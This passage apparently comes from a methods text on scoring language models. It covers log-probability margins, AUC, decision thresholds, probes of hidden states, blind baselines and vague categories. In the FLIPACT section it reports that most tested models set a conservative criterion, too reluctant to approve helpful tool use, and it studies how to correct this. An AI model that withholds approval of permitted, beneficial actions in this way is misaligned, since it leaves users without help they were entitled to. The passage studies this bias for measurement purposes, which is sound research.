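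1. Compare free text with forced choice. If forced choice is much more accurate, the model is failing to print a clear verdict, and reading the margins avoids the problem.
2. If forced choice is also poor, compute the AUC of the margins. If it is high, measure the offset. The diagnosis is miscalibration, which predicts that one threshold, fitted on other questions, will bring accuracy close to $\Phi(z(\text{AUC})/\sqrt{2})$ when members and non-members are equally common. Worked examples should help too.
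3. If the AUC is far below 0.5, check the code and the answer labels. A reversed ranking predicts that no threshold will help, but that plain verdict words may help if letters caused the reversal.
4. If the AUC is near 0.5, train a probe and test it on held-out questions. If the probe does well, the diagnosis is concealment. Moving the threshold or adding examples that only recentre the margins should fail, and recovering the verdict should require access to the hidden states.
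5. If the probe fails as well, the diagnosis is absence. No correction to the output should help. The model may still reach the answer if it can reason first, since that adds new computation.

More than one diagnosis can apply at once. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but its probe scored 0.076 higher than its margins, so the margins had also lost some information. On the short maze paths, the ranking was weak and the probe was only moderately better. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

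When options come in sets, the offset may differ between questions, as it does for the two invented questions whose margins differ by 4. The best single threshold classifies 11 of their 16 files correctly. Using each question's median margin as its threshold classifies 12 correctly and requires no labels. Villuri and colleagues could use one threshold for all 30 structures because the offset was about the same for each.

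### Why the criterion depends on the test set

The criterion $c$ is hard to compare between studies because it measures the threshold from the midpoint of the cases in each test. Suppose a model accepts an option when the evidence for it is above 0, and the evidence has a standard deviation of 1. In three tests, the members average +1, but the non-members' average differs from test to test.

| Non-members in the test | Average evidence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $c$ |
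|---|---|---|---|---|
| near misses | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| ordinary | −1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| obvious | −3 | 0.84 | 0.001 | +1.0 |

The model's threshold is the same in all three tests, but it looks permissive in one and conservative in another. Adding more non-members of the same kind would not change $c$, since each rate is calculated within one class. The apparent difference comes from how strong the evidence is for the cases in each class, which in-or-out labels do not record.

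Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to give every model the same scale of evidence. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Language models annotated what each tool does and how strongly, and a rule computes the answer. If the situation is $v$ steps from normal and the tool moves it by $t$ steps, the evidence for using the tool is

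$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + t|$$

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings things. The answer is Yes if $\Delta U$ is above 0. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room ($v = -2$) back to normal, so $\Delta U = 2$. In a dangerously wet room ($v = 3$) the same humidifier gives $\Delta U = -2$. Because the tool appears in both situations, a model can't get both questions right just by knowing what a humidifier is.

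The researchers asked 44 open models 1,880 such questions and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\big(a\,(\Delta U - \tau)\big)$$

The slope $a$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the amount of evidence at which the model answers Yes half the time, so an unbiased model has a $\tau$ of about 0. Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, 18 had a positive one, meaning they were too reluctant to approve an action. Size alone did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

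The scale is less informative than it seems, because the models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its size. The median Yes-rate was 13 per cent at $\Delta U = -1$, 40 per cent at 0 and 46 per cent at +3. In nine of the 21 models, the Yes-rate never reached 50 per cent, so their $\tau$ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign of $\tau$ and the order of the models. They also show that $\tau$ is almost exactly a linear function of $c/d'$ on the same questions (correlation 0.999). The criteria are comparable largely because every model answered the same questions.

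The criterion also did not carry over well to other tests, so a model that is reluctant on one kind of question may not be reluctant on another. Across 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with $d'$ on three of four other benchmarks, at 0.67 to 0.70. The correlation between $\tau$ on FLIPACT and $c$ on the other benchmarks was close to zero on two, weak on a third (0.19), and 0.51 on the fourth, where it depended on three models.

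FLIPACT also shows the limits of printed answers. It estimated sensitivity and criterion from one sampled answer per question, not from the log-probability margins. It could not estimate either for Qwen3-0.6B, because the model scored the same as a program that always answers Yes.

### A preference for the word "No"

A model that says No too often may require too much evidence, or it may favour the word itself. Dong and colleagues separated these by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No now means that the tool should be used. If $\tau_d$ is the threshold on the evidence and $b$ is the preference for No, then

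$$\tau_{\text{wise}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{mistake}} = \tau_d - b$$

As with swapped answer letters, the average gives $\tau_d$ and half the difference gives $b$.

Qwen3.5-4B looked extremely conservative on the original question, with a criterion of +3.57, because it tended to say No whichever way the question was put ($b$ was +3.99 and $\tau_d$ was −0.42). Two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B behaved similarly. The other 12 of the 16 models tested stayed conservative after the correction. Some of these criteria lie outside the range of evidence in the test, so their exact values mean little.

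The decision model Jev returns a probability that a statement is true, not an answer word, so it cannot be biased toward the word "No". Its criterion on FLIPACT was still +1.35, which means that such a bias cannot be the only cause of conservative criteria. On When2Call, Jev's criterion depended on the available choices. It was very permissive ($c = -1.15$) when the decision was whether to call the tool, but moved to +0.02 when asking the user a question was also an option.

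Reversed questions also work with margins. Suppose the margin of Yes over No for export.py is 3.1 when the question is whether the assistant may edit the file, and 1.9 when it is whether the file is off limits. Half the sum, 2.5, is the model's preference for Yes regardless of the question, and half the difference, 0.6, is its preference for permission once that is removed. This assumes the model treats the two questions as exact opposites. If it handles negation badly, the ranking will be worse under the reversed question, giving it a lower AUC than the original.

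### Moving the threshold without changing the ranking

If threshold and ranking are separate, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues did this by finding a direction in a model's hidden states that separated its own Yes answers from its No answers, and adding a multiple of it while the model ran. They then trained four models to imitate versions of themselves with this change. On five other benchmarks, the trained models became more likely to act, but their AUCs changed by no more than about 0.012.

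Balanced accuracy rose by up to 6 points on benchmarks where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had been too ready to act, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell by up to 4 points, and in one case fell by almost 10. Training instead on the correct answers to the FLIPACT questions improved the ranking and raised accuracy on held-out questions by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

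Someone who can read the log-probabilities can add a constant to the margin, which is simpler than altering the hidden states. Dong and colleagues chose this constant using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark. It improved balanced accuracy in 5 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and made no clear difference in the other 15. It did at least as well as altering the hidden states in 19 of the 20.

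## Ruling out other explanations of a high AUC

Suppose an experimenter asks about a hundred sets of files like the invented one and gets a within-question AUC of 0.94. The scores clearly separate permitted files from forbidden ones. But concluding that the model identifies the boundary between them requires several other assumptions, any of which could be false even with an AUC of 0.94.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
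|---|---|---|
| The ranking depends on the criterion in the prompt | Members stand out whatever the criterion is | Hide the criterion, then change it |
| Simple properties of the options do not produce the ranking | Members are longer, more famous or worded differently | Score the options by those properties alone |
| The score contains information about this particular model (needed only for claims of self-knowledge) | All models have much the same idea of which cases are hard | Score the same cases with other models |
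| The ranking holds close to the boundary | Most non-members are far from it | Test pairs that differ in one relevant feature |
| The set has a sharp boundary | The category is vague, or the labellers disagree | Collect several judgements of each option |

### Hiding the criterion

The first control is to remove the criterion from the prompt, ask about the same options and compute the AUC against the same gold labels. For the files, this means deleting the user's instruction. If the AUC stays near 0.94, the file names alone can produce the result, much as Villuri and colleagues' probe could often detect invalid conclusions without the premises.

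Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options from a multiple-choice examination for Ukrainian appeal-court judges, without the questions. The examination has 11,990 questions with four options each, so guessing gets 25 per cent right. The model saw the options in eight random orders and got 38.3 per cent right. It chose the correct option in all eight orders for 1,419 questions, while random guessing would be expected to do so for fewer than one.

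One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option has "various" instead of "minor". Only the correct option uses the wording of the civil code, so a model that has learned that wording can pick it without seeing the question. However, when Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, this identified the right answer in only 12.8 per cent of the questions.

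He then tried to clean the exam by removing the questions that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. The table shows how five models did on the 8,128 that remained. The position column gives the accuracy that a model's preference for certain letters alone would produce. The last column comes from a sample of at most 400 questions.

| Model | Options only | Expected from position | Difference | With the question |
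|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 | 0.740 |
| Nova Pro | 0.232 | 0.246 | −0.014 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 | 0.426 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 | 0.575 |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to do better than chance, but it chose A 92 per cent of the time, and A was the most common correct answer. GPT-5.6 had no such preference and still got more than half the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well, at 49.3 per cent. Questions that a weaker model can't answer blind may be easy for a stronger one, so the experimenter has to run this control on the model under study.

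The examination has been public since 2024, so the models could have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6 per cent of cases, but was no better at answering those questions blind than the others. This is evidence against memorisation, although he had no equally strong model from before the examination's publication for comparison.

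Hiding the question measures how much of a result the model could achieve without the criterion, and that part of the result is no evidence that the model applies the criterion. A model that scores well with the question hidden may still use the question when it is shown. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 44 points higher with the question shown.

The wording of some options gives no clue to which one is correct. In the multiple-choice part of LEXam, a collection of Swiss law examinations, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got 22.8 per cent right with the question hidden. The experimenter can similarly give the files neutral names, such as file1 to file8, as long as the instruction lists the permitted files by name.

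### Changing the criterion

Changing the criterion is often better than hiding it, because the prompt still looks normal. Suppose a second user permits the four files that the first user forbade. A score that doesn't depend on the instruction ranks the files as before, so its AUC falls from 0.9375 to 0.0625. The two AUCs average exactly 0.5, whatever cues the file names contain. A model that follows the instruction will have a high AUC both times.

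A smaller change, such as allowing edits to deploy.yml and forbidding edits to charts.py, is also informative, because the old ranking then has an AUC of only 0.625.

Ovcharov used the same reasoning to test for position effects, putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracies for the four positions must add up to 1, however strongly it prefers one position. The sum was 2.01 for GPT-5.6, 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.09 for Nova Pro. Nova Pro's sum is within chance variation of 1.

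New non-members can introduce new cues. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's accuracy when it saw only the options fell from 38.6 to 16.8 per cent. This is well below chance, so the options still contained a cue, but it now pointed away from the right answer. Reversing the criterion avoids this problem because the same options are members in one half of the experiment and non-members in the other.

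### Text features and popularity

If the experimenter cannot change the criterion, for example because the gold labels record a fact about the world, they can measure how well simple cues predict the labels with a *blind baseline*, a classifier that sees the options but never uses the model under study. It might use only length or word counts. The experimenter trains it on some questions, tests it on others, and compares its AUC with that of the margins.

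Research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data shows why such baselines matter. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) lists a published method with an AUC of 0.839 on WikiMIA, a standard test for this task. In *Leak It* (2026), a classifier that only counts words reached 0.970 on the same test. Its AUC fell to 0.646 on MIMIR, a test in which the texts from the training data and the other texts come from the same source. The published method's high AUC on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence that it detected anything in the model.

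A strong baseline doesn't prove that the model relies on the same cue. The experimenter can test whether the margins add anything by computing the AUC over only the pairs that the baseline scores about equally. A weak baseline makes it less likely that its cue explains the model's AUC. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that language models assign progressively lower probabilities to events that are improbable, impossible and inconceivable. A baseline that used only how often word sequences occur didn't separate these categories, so those frequencies probably don't explain the models' success.

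Popularity is harder to see in the text. A model may give In a higher probability for a well-known name because the name appeared more often in its training data. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They wrote several versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MuSiQue, one of their four datasets.

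| Model | Wrong options less popular | Wrong options chosen at random | Wrong options more popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.0 | 42.0 |

The two commercial models' scores fell about 9 points from the first column to the last, which suggests a real but moderate effect, while the two open models' scores did not fall. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous but irrelevant name may be easy to rule out.

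Their main evidence for a much larger bias is a correlation averaging −0.86 between choosing correctly and choosing a popular option. But they calculated it on the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even a model that guessed at random would have a negative correlation. About 29 per cent of the errors on this version were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were less popular. That doesn't establish a bias either, because a model with the same overall accuracy on both versions must have changed from wrong to right on as many questions as it changed from right to wrong.

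For an In-or-Out readout, the experimenter can compute an AUC from popularity alone and choose non-members that are at least as popular as the members. Invented names remove familiarity altogether. *COMPS* (2022) introduces a made-up word as a kind of animal and tests whether a model gives it that animal's properties, so the model can't rely on learned associations with the word.

### Difficulty that any model could predict

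Some readouts test what a model knows about itself. The options are questions, and the members are those the model will answer correctly. A high AUC may reflect self-knowledge, or only an ability to recognise questions that are hard for everyone.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models' answers with their actual performance. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities without using them, beyond what a signal shared with other models explains.

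For one or two models per benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked for the judgement 20 times and used the share of yes answers as the score. They compared its AUC with those of three alternatives: the average yes/no judgement of all the models, a simple classifier given only the question's text, and one also given the model's reasoning about its confidence. Both classifiers used surface features such as length and hedging words.

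| Benchmark and model | Own judgement | Average of all models | Question text | Question text and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
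| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The average of all models predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did in six of the seven rows, and about equally well in the other. On SQuAD, the models as a group predicted GPT-4o's results slightly better than GPT-4o did, so its AUC of 0.73 doesn't by itself show self-knowledge.

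This comparison favours the group, because averaging many models' judgements removes noise. A model's own judgement could be noisier and still contain information the average lacks. Moran and Whiting's second test addresses this more directly by comparing pairs of models in which one predicted it could solve a question and the other predicted it couldn't. The first model's prediction was only very weakly related to doing better, with an average rank correlation of 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath. The relation disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy.

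The exception was MathBench, where the correlation was 0.072 and persisted between models of similar accuracy. It came mainly from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their answers reflected an attempt at the task. A margin read after written reasoning has the same flaw if the claim is about self-knowledge.

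These results are good evidence against treating a model's yes or no as private information about its own abilities. They are weaker evidence about log-probabilities, which Moran and Whiting did not have for all the models. The pairwise test used one yes or no per question, and such answers can hide a good ranking, as they did for the model that always answered YES. To test the margins, the experimenter can compare only questions that other models scored equally and check whether the model's own margins still separate its successes from its failures.

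If 20 models all rank poodles above pigeons as mammals, they may all have learned the same fact, so agreement between models is not in itself a problem when testing ordinary set membership. Other models are still useful as baselines when the criterion is hidden, because they may respond to cues in the options that a word count misses.

### Easy non-members

Moran and Whiting found that the models' shared confidence matched their shared performance mainly on questions that nearly all of them got right or nearly all got wrong. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.59 over all questions but 0.23 over those the models were split on. Easy cases can inflate an AUC in the same way.

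Suppose a user permits three files in a folder of charts and forbids the other three. The permitted files have margins of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, and the forbidden ones have margins of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The permitted file has the higher margin in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.667. The experimenter then adds forbidden files from the operating system, each with a margin of −6.

| Operating-system files added | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
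|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 9 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 15 of 18 | 0.833 |
| 27 | 87 of 90 | 0.967 |

The model is no better at telling one chart file from another. The overall AUC is an average of the AUCs against near and far non-members, weighted by how many there are of each:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n_{\text{near}}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{near}} + n_{\text{far}}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{far}}}{n_{\text{near}} + n_{\text{far}}}$$

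An experimenter who fills the set with easy non-members can therefore get almost any AUC up to 1.

It is better to report a separate result for each distance from the boundary. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models that process images confirm false claims about a location, measures how often they accept decoys at each distance from the true place, and reports the shortest distance at which they reliably distinguish a decoy from the true place. When distance can't be expressed as a number, the experimenter can group results by kind of non-member instead. *XCOMPS* (2025), a test of which things have a given property, draws its non-members from the same broad category, from things with similar properties, from things that appear in similar texts, and at random.

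### Pairs that differ in one feature

The strictest test uses pairs of options that differ only in the feature that determines their class. If the user permits edits only in the folder "report", the experimenter can compare report/charts.py with archive/charts.py. Both files have the same name, so the name can't explain a difference between their margins.

The folder name could still explain a high AUC, because a model might consider any file in an archive riskier to edit. The experimenter can rule this out by also asking the model about both files under an instruction that permits edits only in "archive". The invented margins below show how this works.

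| File | User permits "report" | User permits "archive" |
|---|---|---|
| report/charts.py | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| archive/charts.py | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The permitted file scores 0.8 higher under the first instruction and 0.4 higher under the second. The average, 0.6, is the effect of permission. Half the difference between the two gaps, 0.2, is the model's general preference for the report file. As with swapped answer letters, this assumes that the two effects are additive.

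If the rule has a numerical limit, the experimenter can ask about values on both sides of it. For example, if the user permits files smaller than 100 kilobytes, the experimenter can ask about files of 60, 90, 99, 101, 110 and 150 kilobytes. If the model applies the rule, its margins should drop sharply between 99 and 101. If the user changes the limit to 120, the drop should move there. The margins would fall gradually in both cases if the model only considers small files safer. This test comes closest to showing whether the model "knows the boundary", because it checks where the scores change as well as their order.

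### Categories without a sharp edge

If the user had permitted "small" files instead, there would be no exact size at which the margins should drop. "Small" is *vague*, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes from *ambiguous*. A vague word has one meaning with an unclear boundary, while an ambiguous word has several meanings. "Harmful" is both, since it can refer to physical or emotional harm, and each of those has borderline cases.

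*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes several philosophical theories of borderline cases. One is that a word has a sharp boundary, but nobody knows where it lies. Another is that a word has many acceptable boundaries, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true for all of them. A third is that membership is a matter of degree, depending on how closely something resembles a typical member. A probability of 0.5 for a borderline case could reflect ignorance under the first theory and a correct judgement of half-membership under the third.

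People disagree with one another about such cases, and they also change their own minds. Misra and Rayz (2021) review some of the classic experiments in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*. In one, people agreed on the names of typical cups and bowls but disagreed about shapes in between. In another, people judged twice, several weeks apart, whether things like tomatoes were fruit, and often changed their answers for the borderline cases.

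Misra and Rayz also asked whether a model's scores show similar gradations. They gave a small language model sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and measured how strongly it inferred that the room was freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. For this sentence, it scored cool at 0.93, warm at 0.90 and hot at 0.71. In many conditions the scores rose and fell gradually with the temperature, as graded membership would predict. But at 50 degrees Celsius the model scored cold higher than hot, which is a mistake. Misra and Rayz warn that the scores are not degrees of membership.

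A score can also reflect how typical an item is of its category. Penguins are less typical birds than robins, though both are birds. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability that models gave to the category name after prompts such as "A robin is a", using 565 items in ten categories. The log-probabilities correlated with human ratings of typicality at 0.24 to 0.41. A baseline that used only sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller models. A low margin for "penguin" might therefore reflect how atypical penguins are, or how rarely people write that they are birds, rather than uncertainty about whether penguins are birds.

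Disagreement between people is easier to measure. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 invented insurance claims that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory". About 30 people had judged each claim. The researchers compared the share of people who considered a claim covered with the difference between the models' probabilities for covered and not covered.

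GPT-4 came closest to the human judgements. With the plainest wording, its scores explained 60 per cent of the variation in those judgements, and a threshold fitted to the same data predicted the majority's view for 83 per cent of claims. Always predicting "covered" would have been right for 61 per cent. But the models were very sensitive to wording. With 15 models and 138 claims, there were 2,070 model-claim pairs, and the verdict was the same under all nine wordings in only 9 of them. These models are now old, so newer ones may be more consistent.

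GPT-4 could also be confident where people leaned the other way. In one claim, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", but only 17 per cent of people considered the damage covered.

How well scores reflect human disagreement also depends on the category. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), models' judgements of emotions in text correlated with human judgements at 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models agree with one another about emotion concepts more than people do, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a category has a sharp boundary.

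The reverse mismatch also occurs. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) compared models' preferences between opposite features, such as warm and cool, with the features people had listed for various things. The human values were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the models' values varied much more smoothly. Part of this difference comes from the method, because people who list one feature seldom list its opposite. Still, a smooth range of model scores doesn't show that people treat the category as graded.

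An intermediate score can reflect graded membership, disagreement among labellers or the model's uncertainty. To find out which, the experimenter has to collect more judgements and change the prompt.

| Source of the intermediate score | Pattern among labellers | Change to the prompt that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Graded membership | Individuals give middling ratings or change their answers | State an exact definition |
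| Disagreement | Individuals give firm answers, but they differ | Specify whose usage or which meaning counts |
| Model uncertainty | Nearly everyone agrees | Supply the missing facts about the option |

For example, if the margin for classifying a tomato as a fruit becomes strongly positive once the prompt specifies the botanical meaning, the model probably already had the relevant facts about tomatoes. If the margin stays near zero until the prompt explains that tomatoes develop from a flower and contain seeds, the model may have lacked those facts or failed to use them.

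Majority labels hide these differences. If 16 of 30 people accept one option and 14 accept another, the first is labelled in and the second out, although a different group of 30 might have reversed them. A model that gives both the same score loses half the credit for that pair in the AUC, over a distinction that may not exist. It is better to compute the AUC only over options on which nearly all labellers agree. For the others, the experimenter can report how closely the scores follow the share of people who accept each option.

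## Comparing the score with hidden states and with behaviour

Even a margin that passes all the controls above only measures how the model answers a question about an option. The model's hidden states may contain information that the answer doesn't reflect, and the model may act differently when nobody asks the question. To find out, the experimenter has to compare the margin with the hidden states and with what the model does in an ordinary task.

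### How an output score can miss information

The model computes the margin from its final hidden state at the last position of the prompt. If $h$ is that state and $u$ is the difference between the output weights for In and for Out, Villuri and colleagues write the margin as

$$m(x) = u \cdot h(x) = \sum_k u_k\,h_k(x)$$

The margin is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, with weights fixed during the model's training. A linear probe is also a weighted sum, but its weights are chosen to separate members from non-members. With enough labelled data, the best possible probe on the final state ranks options at least as well as the margin does, because the margin is one of the sums it could use.

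Suppose the final state contains two relevant numbers for each file. The first, $p$, is 1 if the user's instruction permits edits to the file and −1 if it forbids them. The second, $s$, measures how safe an edit would ordinarily be. The output weights are 1 for $s$ and $a$ for $p$, so the margin is $s + ap$. The table shows four invented files for three values of $a$.

| File | Gold label | $p$ | $s$ | Margin, $a = 2$ | Margin, $a = 0$ | Margin, $a = -2$ |
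|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charts.py | in | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| deploy.yml | in | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| style.css | out | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| database.py | out | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| **AUC** | | | | **1** | **0.5** | **0** |

A probe that reads $p$ has an AUC of 1 in all three cases, because the hidden states are the same. Depending on one output weight, the margin ranks the files perfectly, no better than chance, or in reverse order.

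In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B's output weights separated valid from invalid conclusions 75 per cent as well as the best probe direction did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the two were indistinguishable.

Laubrock found a case where the output weights used the information in the hidden states poorly until further training. He tested whether models could tell true statements from false ones, with and without negation. Probes separated the two almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not separate them reliably. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, largely fixed this, but on German texts by humans and AIs it made the answers less sensitive on average.

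Information at an earlier layer or position can also fail to reach the final hidden state, so a probe there may find information that no readout at the last position could recover.

### Hidden knowledge in Inside-Out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models contain more factual knowledge than their output probabilities express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score orders possible answers to a question about it. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ is the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ is the score, then

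$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[S(a) > S(b)]$$

This is the within-question AUC, except that ties count as zero instead of one half. Knowledge is perfect if $K = 1$.

A model's value of $K$ for a fact depends on which score is used. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. Their *internal* score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and answer. If the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

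The researchers used about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person's spouse is, which company makes a product, which record label a musician is on, or who wrote a book. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model marked them. The reference answer was missing from the sample for 64 per cent of questions on average, and in those cases the researchers added it. The probe's training questions shared no people, products or answers with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts from its training questions.

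One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the generation probability ranked three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight. P(True) was 0.980 for both Volvo Buses and BMW Group, so the usual half credit for ties would raise its result from 0.625 to 0.6875.

The probe beat the best external score for all three main models on all four kinds of question. On average, $K$ was 40 per cent higher with the probe. This is a relative difference, so an external value of 0.50 would correspond to an internal value of 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 per cent for Mistral 7B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 generated answers per question, the gap was 12.5 per cent.

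In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This knowledge helps little when the model has to generate the answer itself. Choosing the generated answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent when the researchers added any reference answers missing from the generated ones.

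### Reconciling hidden knowledge with a misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent hidden knowledge in their experiments was already in the output margins, and that a misplaced threshold concealed it. Their study and *Inside-Out* compare different things, so the findings don't necessarily conflict, even though they seem to.

Villuri and colleagues measured the gap in AUC between the printed answers and the probe. For the smallest model, the printed answers were at chance, and the margins alone closed 83 per cent of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues measured their 40 per cent gap from output scores. Their $K$ depends only on ranking, so a misplaced threshold cannot cause any of that gap. The comparable gap in the logic task, between margin and probe, was about 9 per cent for the smallest model and 1 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

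The remaining difference, between 1 or 9 per cent and 40, could have several causes:

- The logic prompts contained all the premises needed to judge the conclusion. The factual questions required the model to recall obscure facts, which may affect its hidden states without reaching the output.
- The wrong answers in *Inside-Out* were mostly ones the model had generated itself, so they tended to have high generation probabilities. The reference answers that the researchers added were ones it had failed to generate, so they tended to have low ones. This puts the generation probability at a disadvantage. P(True), which asks for a verdict, was the best external score in every setting.
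- The logic study used the difference between two verdict logits, while *Inside-Out* used the probability of "True" alone. The two rank answers identically if the verdicts share all the probability, but rounding can create ties, which $K$ counts as errors.
- The models differed, and two of the gaps in *Inside-Out*, 14 and 12.5 per cent, are not far above the 9 per cent in the logic task.

Villuri and colleagues also warn that probes on generated answers may detect visible features of the text. When they tested this, a classifier using ten such features did at least as well as the probes. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which rules out some cues, such as the question's difficulty. A text-only baseline on their answer pairs would show how much of the probe's advantage the remaining cues explain.

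A misplaced threshold can explain why a model's printed verdicts are much worse than a probe's, and output scores can still rank obscure facts less well than hidden states do. An experimenter who finds a gap should report results for the printed answers, the output scores and the probe, because comparing only the printed answers with the probe doesn't show whether the loss comes from the threshold or from the scores' ranking.

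### Separating a judgement from its wording

The wording of the question can also create a gap between margins and hidden states. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own answers were correct, then changed how the models had to reply, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect or by making No mean correct. They wanted to know whether the change altered the models' judgement or only how well the models expressed it.

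Their method has six steps:

1. Show the model the same question and proposed answer under several instructions, and record the final hidden state just before each verdict.
2. Subtract the states in pairs. The question and answer are the same in both, so the difference reflects the instruction.
3. Centre the differences by subtracting their average, and find the directions in which they vary most. Keep only directions that two halves of the data agree on. The median number was eight. Together they form the *expression subspace*.
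4. Fit an ordinary readout to the gold labels under the usual yes/no question. Its direction $w$ points from the average state for incorrect answers to the average state for correct ones.
5. Remove the part of $w$ that lies in the expression subspace. If the columns of $E$ are its directions, the result is $w' = w - EE^\top w$.
6. Test $w'$ on new questions, under instructions that were not used to find the subspace.

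Finding the subspace requires no gold labels, but fitting the readout does. The researchers call the score given by $w'$ the *isolated judgement*.

The table shows AUCs for separating correct from incorrect answers, averaged over 14 combinations of four models and four datasets. The first row uses the margin between the two verdict words, and the last row uses a readout fitted separately under each instruction with gold labels.

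| Score | Usual yes/no question | "Is the answer incorrect?" | "No" stands for correct | "False" stands for correct | "0" stands for correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict margin | 0.788 | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.769 |
| Ordinary readout | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| Isolated judgement | 0.818 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
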